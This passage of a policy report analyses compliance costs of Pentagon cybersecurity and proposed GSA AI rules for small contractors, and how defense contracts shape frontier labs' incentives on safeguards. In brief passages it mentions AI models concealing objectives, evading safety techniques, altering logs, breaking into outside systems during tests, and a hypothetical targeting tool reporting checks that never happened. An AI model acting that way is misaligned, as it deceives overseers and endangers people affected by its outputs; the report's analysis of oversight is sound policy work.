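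The missing cost of new controls can be much larger than the cost of the assessment. The Pentagon did count new controls at Level 3, where it expected a small firm to spend $2.7 million installing them and $490,000 a year maintaining them. The Level 3 assessment itself is well under 1% of that total. Level 3 is an extreme case, because its controls guard against the most advanced attackers.

The federal Small Business Administration (SBA 2026) estimates that a small firm's total costs can reach about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. The agency represents small firms within the government, and its announcement doesn't show how it reached these figures. If the figures are right, a firm that assesses itself still bears about two-thirds of the cost. Dropping the outside assessment saves about $205,000 by the SBA's estimate and $67,000 over three years by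 the Pentagon's.

### Why the same bill weighs more on a small firm

Most of this work doesn't shrink with a firm's sales. One commenter asked the Pentagon to consider a company that receives about 30 sensitive documents in three years and keeps them on ten computers. The Pentagon refused to scale the rules down because one document needs the same protection as many.

Suppose a machine shop earns $1 million from defense over three years, while a large contractor earns $1 billion. A $37,000 self-assessment would take these shares of their revenue:

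$37,000 ÷ $1 million = **3.7%**

$37,000 ÷ $1 billion = **0.0037%**

An outside certificate would cost the shop about 10.5% of its defense revenue. If its profit margin were 10%, that would be slightly more than its entire profit. The large contractor's certificate would cost slightly more in dollars but only 0.012% of its revenue. Even if the contractor had fifty systems to certify, the certificates would cost about 0.6% of its revenue.

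The shop can try to recover the money through its prices. CSIS notes that with a fixed-price contract, it has to build the cost into its bid. The Pentagon declined to state that firms could claim reassessment costs back. If the shop spreads the cost of its certificate over 2,000 pump housings, each one costs $52 more, while a larger rival that makes 200,000 adds about 60 cents to each.

Waiting also hurts newcomers most. The Pentagon considered letting suppliers get certified after winning a contract but rejected the idea, fearing delays if they failed. A company seeking its first defense contract may therefore have to pay for new systems and an assessment before knowing whether it will earn anything, while an established competitor already has both. Experts Host interviewed said the shortage of assessors makes the wait longer and the fees higher. If the machine shop missed a $500,000 order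 because no assessor was free, it would lose $50,000 in profit at the same 10% margin, more than the assessor's fee.

### Whether small firms have left

The Pentagon was losing suppliers long before CMMC. The number of companies with Pentagon prime contracts fell by more than a quarter, from 67,768 in fiscal 2015 to 48,476 in fiscal 2022 (Hyatt and Everhart, *The "Shrinking" Defense Industrial Base*, 2024). CMMC entered contracts only in November 2025, so it can hardly explain that decline, although the older security clause may have contributed.

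By the end of the period, about 65% of the small businesses in the data had stopped receiving contracts, compared with 59% of larger ones. The narrow gap suggests that most of the causes affected firms of every size.

Hyatt and Everhart emailed about 45,000 companies that seemed to have left defense contracting to ask why. Only about 1% of the emails brought a response. Among 679 usable replies, 24% came from companies that had stopped bidding because of something they disliked about working with the Pentagon. One described itself as a small shop that could not comply with the NIST security standard. Another 19% were still bidding but hadn't won anything recently. Hyatt and Everhart conclude that existing estimates probably overstate the number of departures by about half. The 24% is only a rough estimate, because there were so few replies and annoyed companies were perhaps more likely to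 answer.

The evidence since CMMC began is thinner. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that the Pentagon justified the suspension partly with research suggesting that Phase II would drive many businesses out, but that research is a forecast. SBA says many firms left or considered leaving but gives no number for either group. Lampert and Stone report that three aerospace companies told Reuters they each had a handful of suppliers who would not comply with the stricter requirements. Losing even a few suppliers could matter a great deal if one is the only maker of a particular valve. In the same story, an aerospace industry association blames the accumulation of regulations rather than CMMC alone.

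In a survey by the cybersecurity vendor Kiteworks, 55% of contractors said that after the suspension they were bidding on work they would previously have avoided because of Level 2, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors*. This suggests that CMMC made firms pass up certain contracts, which reduces competition but isn't the same as leaving the defense market. Some of these bidders may have misunderstood the suspension, since 48% of contractors didn't know they still had to assess themselves.

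The Pentagon could use its own contract records to compare small firms that handle controlled information with similar firms that don't, before and after November 2025. If both groups shrank at the same rate, CMMC was probably not the main reason for the decline.

### Duties that depend on somebody else's model

A small company that sells AI to the military usually builds on a model that a larger company trained. When it does, there are some duties it cannot perform, however much it spends. The most detailed complaints concern the June 2026 draft of the General Services Administration's AI clause, parts of which the agency later softened. They come from trade groups whose members would profit from a lighter clause, so each claim needs checking against how the software works.

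A company that rents access to a model can't see how the developer trained it, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The draft clause would have required contractors to certify within 30 days of an award whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws, and to supply, on request, the methods used to test it for bias. A small company can describe its own instructions to the model and check samples of the answers, but it needs the developer to provide the rest of the information.

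The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, similarly argues that a company that downloads an open-weight model can't certify that nobody intentionally introduced a bias. The company has the weights but can't audit the developer's choice of training data. This complaint seems justified, since testing the model wouldn't establish what its developer intended.

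The draft also let a contractor show diligence by passing the clause on to the model's developer or obtaining a signed statement that the developer complied. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that the major labs sell on standard terms and don't write statements for individual customers' contracts. A contractor that uses an open-weight model accepts an "as is" license, and the developer may not know that the contractor exists. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, also called passing the clause on to open-weight developers unworkable. The objection is weaker for commercial labs, because a lab could publish one signed statement for all its customers at little cost, and the government might be able to make it do so even though a ten-person company can't.

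The draft would have required contractors to give 30 days' notice before a planned material change to the model. The coalition pointed out that contractors may learn of a change only when the lab publishes release notes. The Association for Competitive Technology added that the draft treated any modification that "could affect" trustworthiness or security as material, which might include hundreds of routine adjustments a day.

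The severity of this problem depends on what the company buys. A downloaded open-weight model stays the same until the company replaces it, and a lab that hosts a model can agree to keep one version available. Open-weight models therefore give the company more control over updates, though they make it harder to get promises from the developer.

Some of the coalition's requests concern duties its members could perform but would rather not. It wants contractors to be allowed to improve their products with government feedback, once they have removed identifying details. It also wants GSA to excuse a contractor whenever a lab refuses to cooperate. That would protect an honest small company, but it would also let the lab refuse without consequences. GSA could instead excuse the company only if it reports exactly what the lab refused to provide, so that officials can decide whether to buy the product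 anyway.

An alignment clause could reasonably cover what a small company controls: the tool's permissions, a reliable log and tests of the finished product. These tests could still be expensive. If each run cost 50 cents in computing, a 30,000-run test would cost $15,000, before paying anyone to write scenarios or investigate failures. A company that adopted a new model every two months would need 18 such tests in three years, for $270,000. It could skip some model versions, but only while the lab kept the old ones available.

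The association says its typical member has fewer than ten developers and no lawyer or compliance staff. Paying a lawyer just to work out which duties apply can use up a meaningful share of such a company's profit on a contract.

### Ways to reduce the burden

Suppose a company with twelve employees has a $400,000 contract for a tool that proposes targets from drone footage. The company fine-tunes a certified model on past reports by military analysts. Nearly all of those reports name a target and state that the analyst checked it against a second source. The model learns to name a target even when the footage is poor, and to report a second check that never took place.

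An exemption for contracts below, say, $1 million would spare this company all the costs of an alignment requirement. It would also leave the tool untested, even though a false target from a cheap tool can kill as many people as one from an expensive tool. A threshold based on the model's capability might also exclude the tool if the company had built it on a mid-sized model. The Association for Competitive Technology suggests tying duties to the amount and sensitivity of the government data involved. That makes sense for preventing leaks, but a tool can do great harm with little data. A threshold based on what the tool is allowed to do would cover it, provided officials describe its use honestly.

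The company could save more by inheriting certificates from the model's developer. The coalition proposes that contractors rely on the developer's published security certificates, or that GSA negotiate terms with the labs once and publish a list of accepted suppliers. GSA has far more bargaining power than a small company, and hundreds of products could share one assessment. But a security certificate doesn't cover the model's behavior, and any behavior tests the lab had certified wouldn't apply to the fine-tuned version. All the documents in the file could be accurate even if nobody had tested the tool the analysts use. Fine-tuning should therefore cancel the inherited test results, though the company could still rely on the lab's security certificate for the original model.

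Government-funded testing could catch the false checks if the testers used the fine-tuned version and included poor footage. The Pentagon refused to subsidize CMMC compliance in the final rule, saying this was outside the rule's scope, although its own staff do Level 3 assessments for free. CSIS suggests ten-year government loans for small contractors, which the government might forgive if the contractors meet performance targets, and it points to state grants in Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon. Loans and grants would help companies pay but wouldn't add testers. The Pentagon's operational test office has already lost half its staff, so a small company might avoid a large testing bill but wait a long time for the test, and it would still have to pay to fix whatever the testers found.

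In a shared secure environment, the Pentagon or a cloud provider would supply approved models, fixed versions, access limits and logs, and small companies would build their products inside it. They wouldn't have to buy all these controls themselves, which could reduce the cost of meeting the requirement as well as the cost of proving they met it. The environment could prevent the targeting tool from sending commands to a weapon, and someone reading its log could see that the tool never made the second check. But it wouldn't stop the tool from proposing the wrong building, because the tool is authorized to propose targets. A flaw in the environment could also expose every company using it.

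Later deadlines would let small companies spread out their spending. PSC asked GSA for a phased timetable, while the Pentagon refused to give small firms a separate one under CMMC. Extra time is risky because the military would be using the tool throughout it, and CMMC's own deadlines have slipped by years. The Pentagon could instead expand what the tool is allowed to do in stages. At first the tool could only sort footage for analysts who review all of it, and it could start proposing targets once the fine-tuned version passed tests that the company had never seen.

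If those tests cost $150,000, they would consume more than a third of the company's $400,000 contract. The Pentagon could pay for them separately, since it wants to use the tool for targeting. If it won't pay and the company can't, the tool should not be used for targeting. The Pentagon was similarly strict about CMMC, writing in the Federal Register that a small business unable to meet the security standard should not be handling the information.

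## What these rules give frontier labs reason to do

A frontier lab can easily afford to run a test that would be too expensive for a small company, or to turn the contract down. So the Pentagon can impose an alignment requirement on a lab only if the lab wants the work enough to accept it.

### What the work is worth to a lab

A lab that thinks only about its own interests accepts a requirement when

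expected gain from defense work > cost of compliance + losses elsewhere

The expected gain is the profit and other benefits of the work, multiplied by the chance of winning it. Losses elsewhere include customers or staff who leave in protest and commercial releases that the requirement delays.

The direct revenue from defense contracts is small for these labs. The agreements that four labs signed in July 2025 are worth up to $200 million each over two years, or $100 million a year if the Pentagon spends the full amount. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), up from $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026). OpenAI’s revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November,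 according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

| Lab | Annual revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in 2025 | $5.6 billion (third quarter × 4) | 1.8% |
| Anthropic in 2026 | $68 billion (third quarter × 4) | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | $50 billion (annualized, November 2026) | 0.2% |
| Google | $350 billion (its parent Alphabet, 2024) | 0.03% |

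In one year, Anthropic's growth reduced the agreement from a useful source of revenue to a negligible one. Later awards may be larger, but the Pentagon didn't disclose how much, if anything, it would pay the eight companies in its May 2026 agreements, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A deal would have to be worth $3.4 billion a year to reach 5% of Anthropic's current revenue.

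At the 15% adjusted operating margin that Anthropic reported for the quarter, $100 million in sales yields only $15 million in profit. A few million dollars of extra testing would leave most of that. But if the tests also delayed a new model for all customers by a month, and that model would have raised Anthropic's sales by 5%, the company would lose about $280 million in sales and, at the same margin, $42 million in profit. A lab could therefore accept a demanding test of its military version and still refuse a much simpler test that delayed its commercial release.

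For some suppliers, a dispute over a model could also damage their other government business. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, launches military satellites, and Microsoft and Amazon sell the government software and cloud computing.

### Influence, access and protection

Defense work brings a lab other benefits. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the Pentagon. The prototypes that the labs agreed to build in 2025 became the basis for tools on classified networks, so the first agreement gave them a way into later work. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told Biddle that the terms had the labs' engineers working "in lockstep" with the department. Engineers in that position can argue for safeguards, but they can also steer future requirements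 toward what their product already does.

A lab that stays out of defense work can't enter quickly if it later changes its mind. Anthropic's clearance for classified work took 18 months, during which a rival could have released several models.

Political protection may be worth more to a lab than any contract. In June 2026, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models, according to Fortune (2026). That weekend, Hegseth boasted that he had kicked the company out of the Pentagon "forever". Executives at other labs could reasonably fear that the contract dispute led to the export control, though the timing doesn't prove it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that the government's actions and attitudes toward it could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*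 (2026). Losing 1% of its current revenue would reduce its profit by about $100 million a year, nearly seven times what it might earn from the Pentagon agreement.

### Two labs and one contract

Suppose two equally good labs compete for a contract with a profit of $15 million. Each can keep a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks some requests, at a cost of $2 million to whichever lab wins. The buyer dislikes the safeguard and chooses the lab that drops it. If both labs make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A lab's expected profit is then:

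| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab keeps it** | $6.5 million | $0 |
| **Lab drops it** | $15 million | $7.5 million |

Whatever the rival does, the lab earns more by dropping the safeguard. Both labs may sincerely want to keep it and still drop it.

If every bidder must have the safeguard, each lab again has an even chance of winning, and its expected profit is $6.5 million. Both labs have the same $2 million cost, so each can add it to its bid and recover it from the buyer.

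Anthropic seems to reason similarly about slowing the development of the most capable models. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

The example leaves out profit lost from other customers, which can reverse the result. If a lab would lose more than $8.5 million this way by dropping the safeguard, it does better to keep it, whatever its rival does. At a 15% margin, that is the profit on $57 million in sales, less than a thousandth of Anthropic's current revenue. A fairly small public backlash should therefore outweigh a contract of this size. If a large lab drops a safeguard anyway, it probably expects little backlash or wants something beyond the contract's profit.

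A buyer who dislikes the safeguard has no reason to require it, so Congress would have to make it mandatory.

### What happened in 2026

The events of 2026 fit the first half of the example fairly well. After Anthropic refused to drop its two prohibitions, its rivals took the work. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth that all eight May agreements reportedly allowed any "lawful operational use" (Warren, 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). She also cited reporting that officials hoped these deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. In August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, the platform it had once discussed for Claude (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

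OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the competition in similar terms. Tillipman quotes him telling staff that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would effectively say, "We'll do whatever you want." But he also hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". The models in the two-lab example are equally good, but a lab with a clearly better model can keep some safeguards that the buyer dislikes for as long as its lead lasts.

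Refusing a term may now cost a lab more than the lost contract. The trade group CCIA, whose members include large technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a supply chain law into a way to coerce suppliers. It quotes Judge Henderson, who wrote in dissent that the majority would treat a contractor as a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce" restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. A lab that refuses a term might then also lose its sales to other defense contractors, so the zero in the table should be negative.

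Customers and staff pushed the other way. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store, according to Tillipman. OpenAI then amended its announced terms, evidently in response to the backlash, but kept the contract.

Anthropic did well commercially after its exclusion. Some customers asked to pause or cancel contracts in March, Axios reported, but the company's revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to Nolan. In November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, while OpenAI, which had taken the Pentagon work, had barely increased its revenue in two months. Amodei had told customers in March that the designation would not affect the vast majority of them (*A statement from Dario Amodei*), and these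 figures suggest he was right.

Refusing may still have hurt Anthropic's business, since nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without the dispute. Its prospectus warns that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). However, a company selling shares has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of. Landymore attributes OpenAI's flat revenue largely to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, so the flat revenue doesn't show that military work drives customers away.

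Anthropic was also an unusual test case because it had a leading product and fast-growing sales to businesses, and was already known for caution. A lab that earned a third of its revenue from the government would have had a much harder choice. The dispute is also weak evidence of how labs would respond to an alignment requirement, because Anthropic was defending restrictions on its customer. Anthropic and its rivals might have gladly accepted a duty to test for deception. The Pentagon has never made such a duty a condition for every bidder, so the second half of the two-lab example remains untested.

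### How long a supplier stays indispensable

Military commanders depended heavily on Claude when the dispute began, which should have given Anthropic a lot of bargaining power, but that power faded as the Pentagon switched to other models. By June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows, Fortune reports. By September about 90% of its classified work had moved, including everything in Maven, Emil Michael told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said it was a mistake to rely on one model, regardless of which company made the model.

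Michael, who had an interest in saying so, also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the government platform's lack of agents and email integration, so the comparison is partly unfair to the replacement models.

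Anthropic kept some leverage where it had something rivals lacked. According to Breaking Defense, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model, known for its hacking ability, despite the ban.

Having more suppliers makes an alignment requirement more credible, because the Pentagon can reject a model that fails its tests and still have others to use. It also makes it easier for the Pentagon to choose the lab that sets the fewest conditions. There is less competition than the list of eight companies suggests. Michael said it included "infrastructure companies" such as Microsoft and Amazon as well as model developers, and Reflection, a startup, had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote. If the Pentagon wants one of the most capable models, it may have only three or four realistic choices, and two refusals could make it withdraw a requirement.

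### A separate model for the military

A lab can satisfy the Pentagon without changing what it sells to everyone else. Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security customers, and Vincent describes the models now on GenAI.mil as tuned for government. The earlier calculation shows why a separate military version is attractive. If only that version has to pass a slow test, the lab can release the commercial one immediately.

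The Pentagon's standards would then not spread to commercial models. The Pentagon could also ask for a version with fewer safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected this wording, and that the Pentagon removed it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. If OpenAI's account is right, it refused a term the Pentagon wanted and still kept the work.

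Some benefits may spread anyway. The military and commercial versions usually share most of their training, so a fault that testers find in one probably exists in the other, and the lab's engineers will know about it. Maintaining two very different models is also expensive.

Separation has a drawback for the military too, because it leaves less evidence of how the model behaves. METR was more confident in Claude Opus 4.6 because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. A model that exists only on classified networks has far fewer users, and outside researchers can't examine it. The Pentagon could reduce both problems by requiring the lab to state how the two versions differ and to run the same deception tests on each.

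### Working toward the certificate

A certificate also gives a lab a reason to concentrate on whatever the assessors check. Suppose a lab has 50 people working on alignment, and a certificate covering unauthorized actions requires 20 of them. Unless the lab hires 20 more, two-fifths of its alignment staff stop looking for problems the certificate doesn't cover, such as models that hide their aims.

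The training that improved Claude Sonnet 4's test score but not its audit results shows how this could go wrong. The Pentagon could make the same mistake. Warren complained that when it announced the May agreements, the only evidence of success it gave was the amount of use. More than 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts, but those figures don't measure the quality of the answers.

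But measurement can also direct effort to the right place. In Gujarat, factories polluted less once auditors had a reason to report accurately. A lab that did little testing before might do more, and there is no public evidence that a lab has moved staff away from important safety work to earn a certificate. That danger will probably grow as models improve. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If so, a fixed test would measure less each year, while the lab kept paying for it.

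A lab that must disclose the faults it finds may also search less, or keep quiet about the results, as some New York employers did with their hiring audits. Anthropic's recent conduct is some evidence against this, since it published the results of its search for break-ins only weeks before asking investors for $81 billion. Its prospectus was candid partly because securities law can make a company selling shares liable for misleading omissions. Labs also have commercial reasons to search, since customers will discover some faults themselves. Still, Anthropic is only one company, with a reputation for safety to protect, and a general warning to investors is much less damaging than telling a customer which model altered which log.

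### Rules that rivals cannot afford

Once a lab can comply cheaply, it may want everyone else to be required to comply too. A requirement that costs $15 million a year would take about 0.02% of Anthropic's current revenue, but 15% of the revenue of a lab with $100 million in sales. If the rule drove the smaller lab out of the defense market, the larger one could charge more. This disadvantage applies to small labs that train their own models as well as to small integrators that build on them.

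There is less evidence than one might expect that large AI companies support these rules to burden startups. They have mostly tried to weaken federal AI clauses. Nvidia wanted GSA to limit who had to comply, and Palantir objected to being held responsible for other companies' models. Anthropic did support California's SB 53, but that law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would be a poor way to burden startups. The Pentagon's agreement with Reflection also suggests the current barriers to entry are low, at least for a startup with Nvidia's backing.

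The suspicion is still useful when officials write a requirement, because it can prompt them to check whether the requirement reduces a particular risk or merely favors companies with large compliance departments. For example, requiring a log that the agent can't change protects the user whichever company supplies the agent, while requiring a company to employ 50 alignment researchers mostly shields large labs from competition.

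### Rewarding the safer bidder

The Pentagon could also reverse the incentive in the two-lab example by making the safer lab more likely to win. Suppose officials score bidders from 0 to 100 on capability and on evidence of alignment:

| | Capability | Evidence of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 94 | 25 |
| Lab B | 85 | 80 |

Let *w* be the weight on alignment. Lab B wins when its advantage in evidence outweighs its disadvantage in capability:

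55*w* > 9(1 − *w*), which gives *w* > 14%.

If alignment counts for 10% of the score, Lab A wins and Lab B learns that its testing wasn't worth the money. At 20%, Lab B wins, and Lab A has a reason to test more before the next competition. The weight has to be large enough to change who wins, so a token mention of safety in the solicitation does nothing. Officials also have to score the quality of the tests and not just how few faults a lab reports, because otherwise they would reward the lab that had barely looked for them.

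Paying for tests is simpler. If the Pentagon buys the testing as a separate item, the lab doesn't have to choose between safety and profit, and the government gets a clear claim to the results. But payment alone wouldn't preserve the safeguard in the two-lab example, because a lab gains nothing from a promise to cover the $2 million cost if the buyer still gives the contract to its rival.

A third method is to give more of the work to models that test better. The Air Force did something similar with fighter engines. Unhappy with the durability of Pratt & Whitney's F100, it bought about three-quarters of its fighter engines for 1985 from General Electric, then made the two companies compete for a share of the order each year, which gave both a continuing reason to make their engines more reliable. The Pentagon could similarly route more tasks to the AI agent with the better record, and with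 usage fees, that agent's developer would earn more. Agents are harder to compare than engines, however, because mechanics can count the hours between an engine's repairs, while an agent that conceals its mistakes may appear to have the better record.

No defense purchase of a frontier model is publicly known to have rewarded evidence of alignment in one of these ways. Hegseth's criteria of speed and objectivity cover at most a small part of alignment. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed how it chose the eight companies in May. Warren asked what tests it uses to compare the accuracy and soundness of different providers' models. Reflection had no public model, so it can't have won its place among the eight with a record of safe public use.

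The threat of losing federal business may already have some effect. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August, after AI models had broken into outside systems during tests, technology companies were pitching ideas to the government to keep their federal contracts. The White House was then working with companies on safety measures, but kept the measures secret. A lab would need to know which measures counted if it wanted to win its next contract by being safer.
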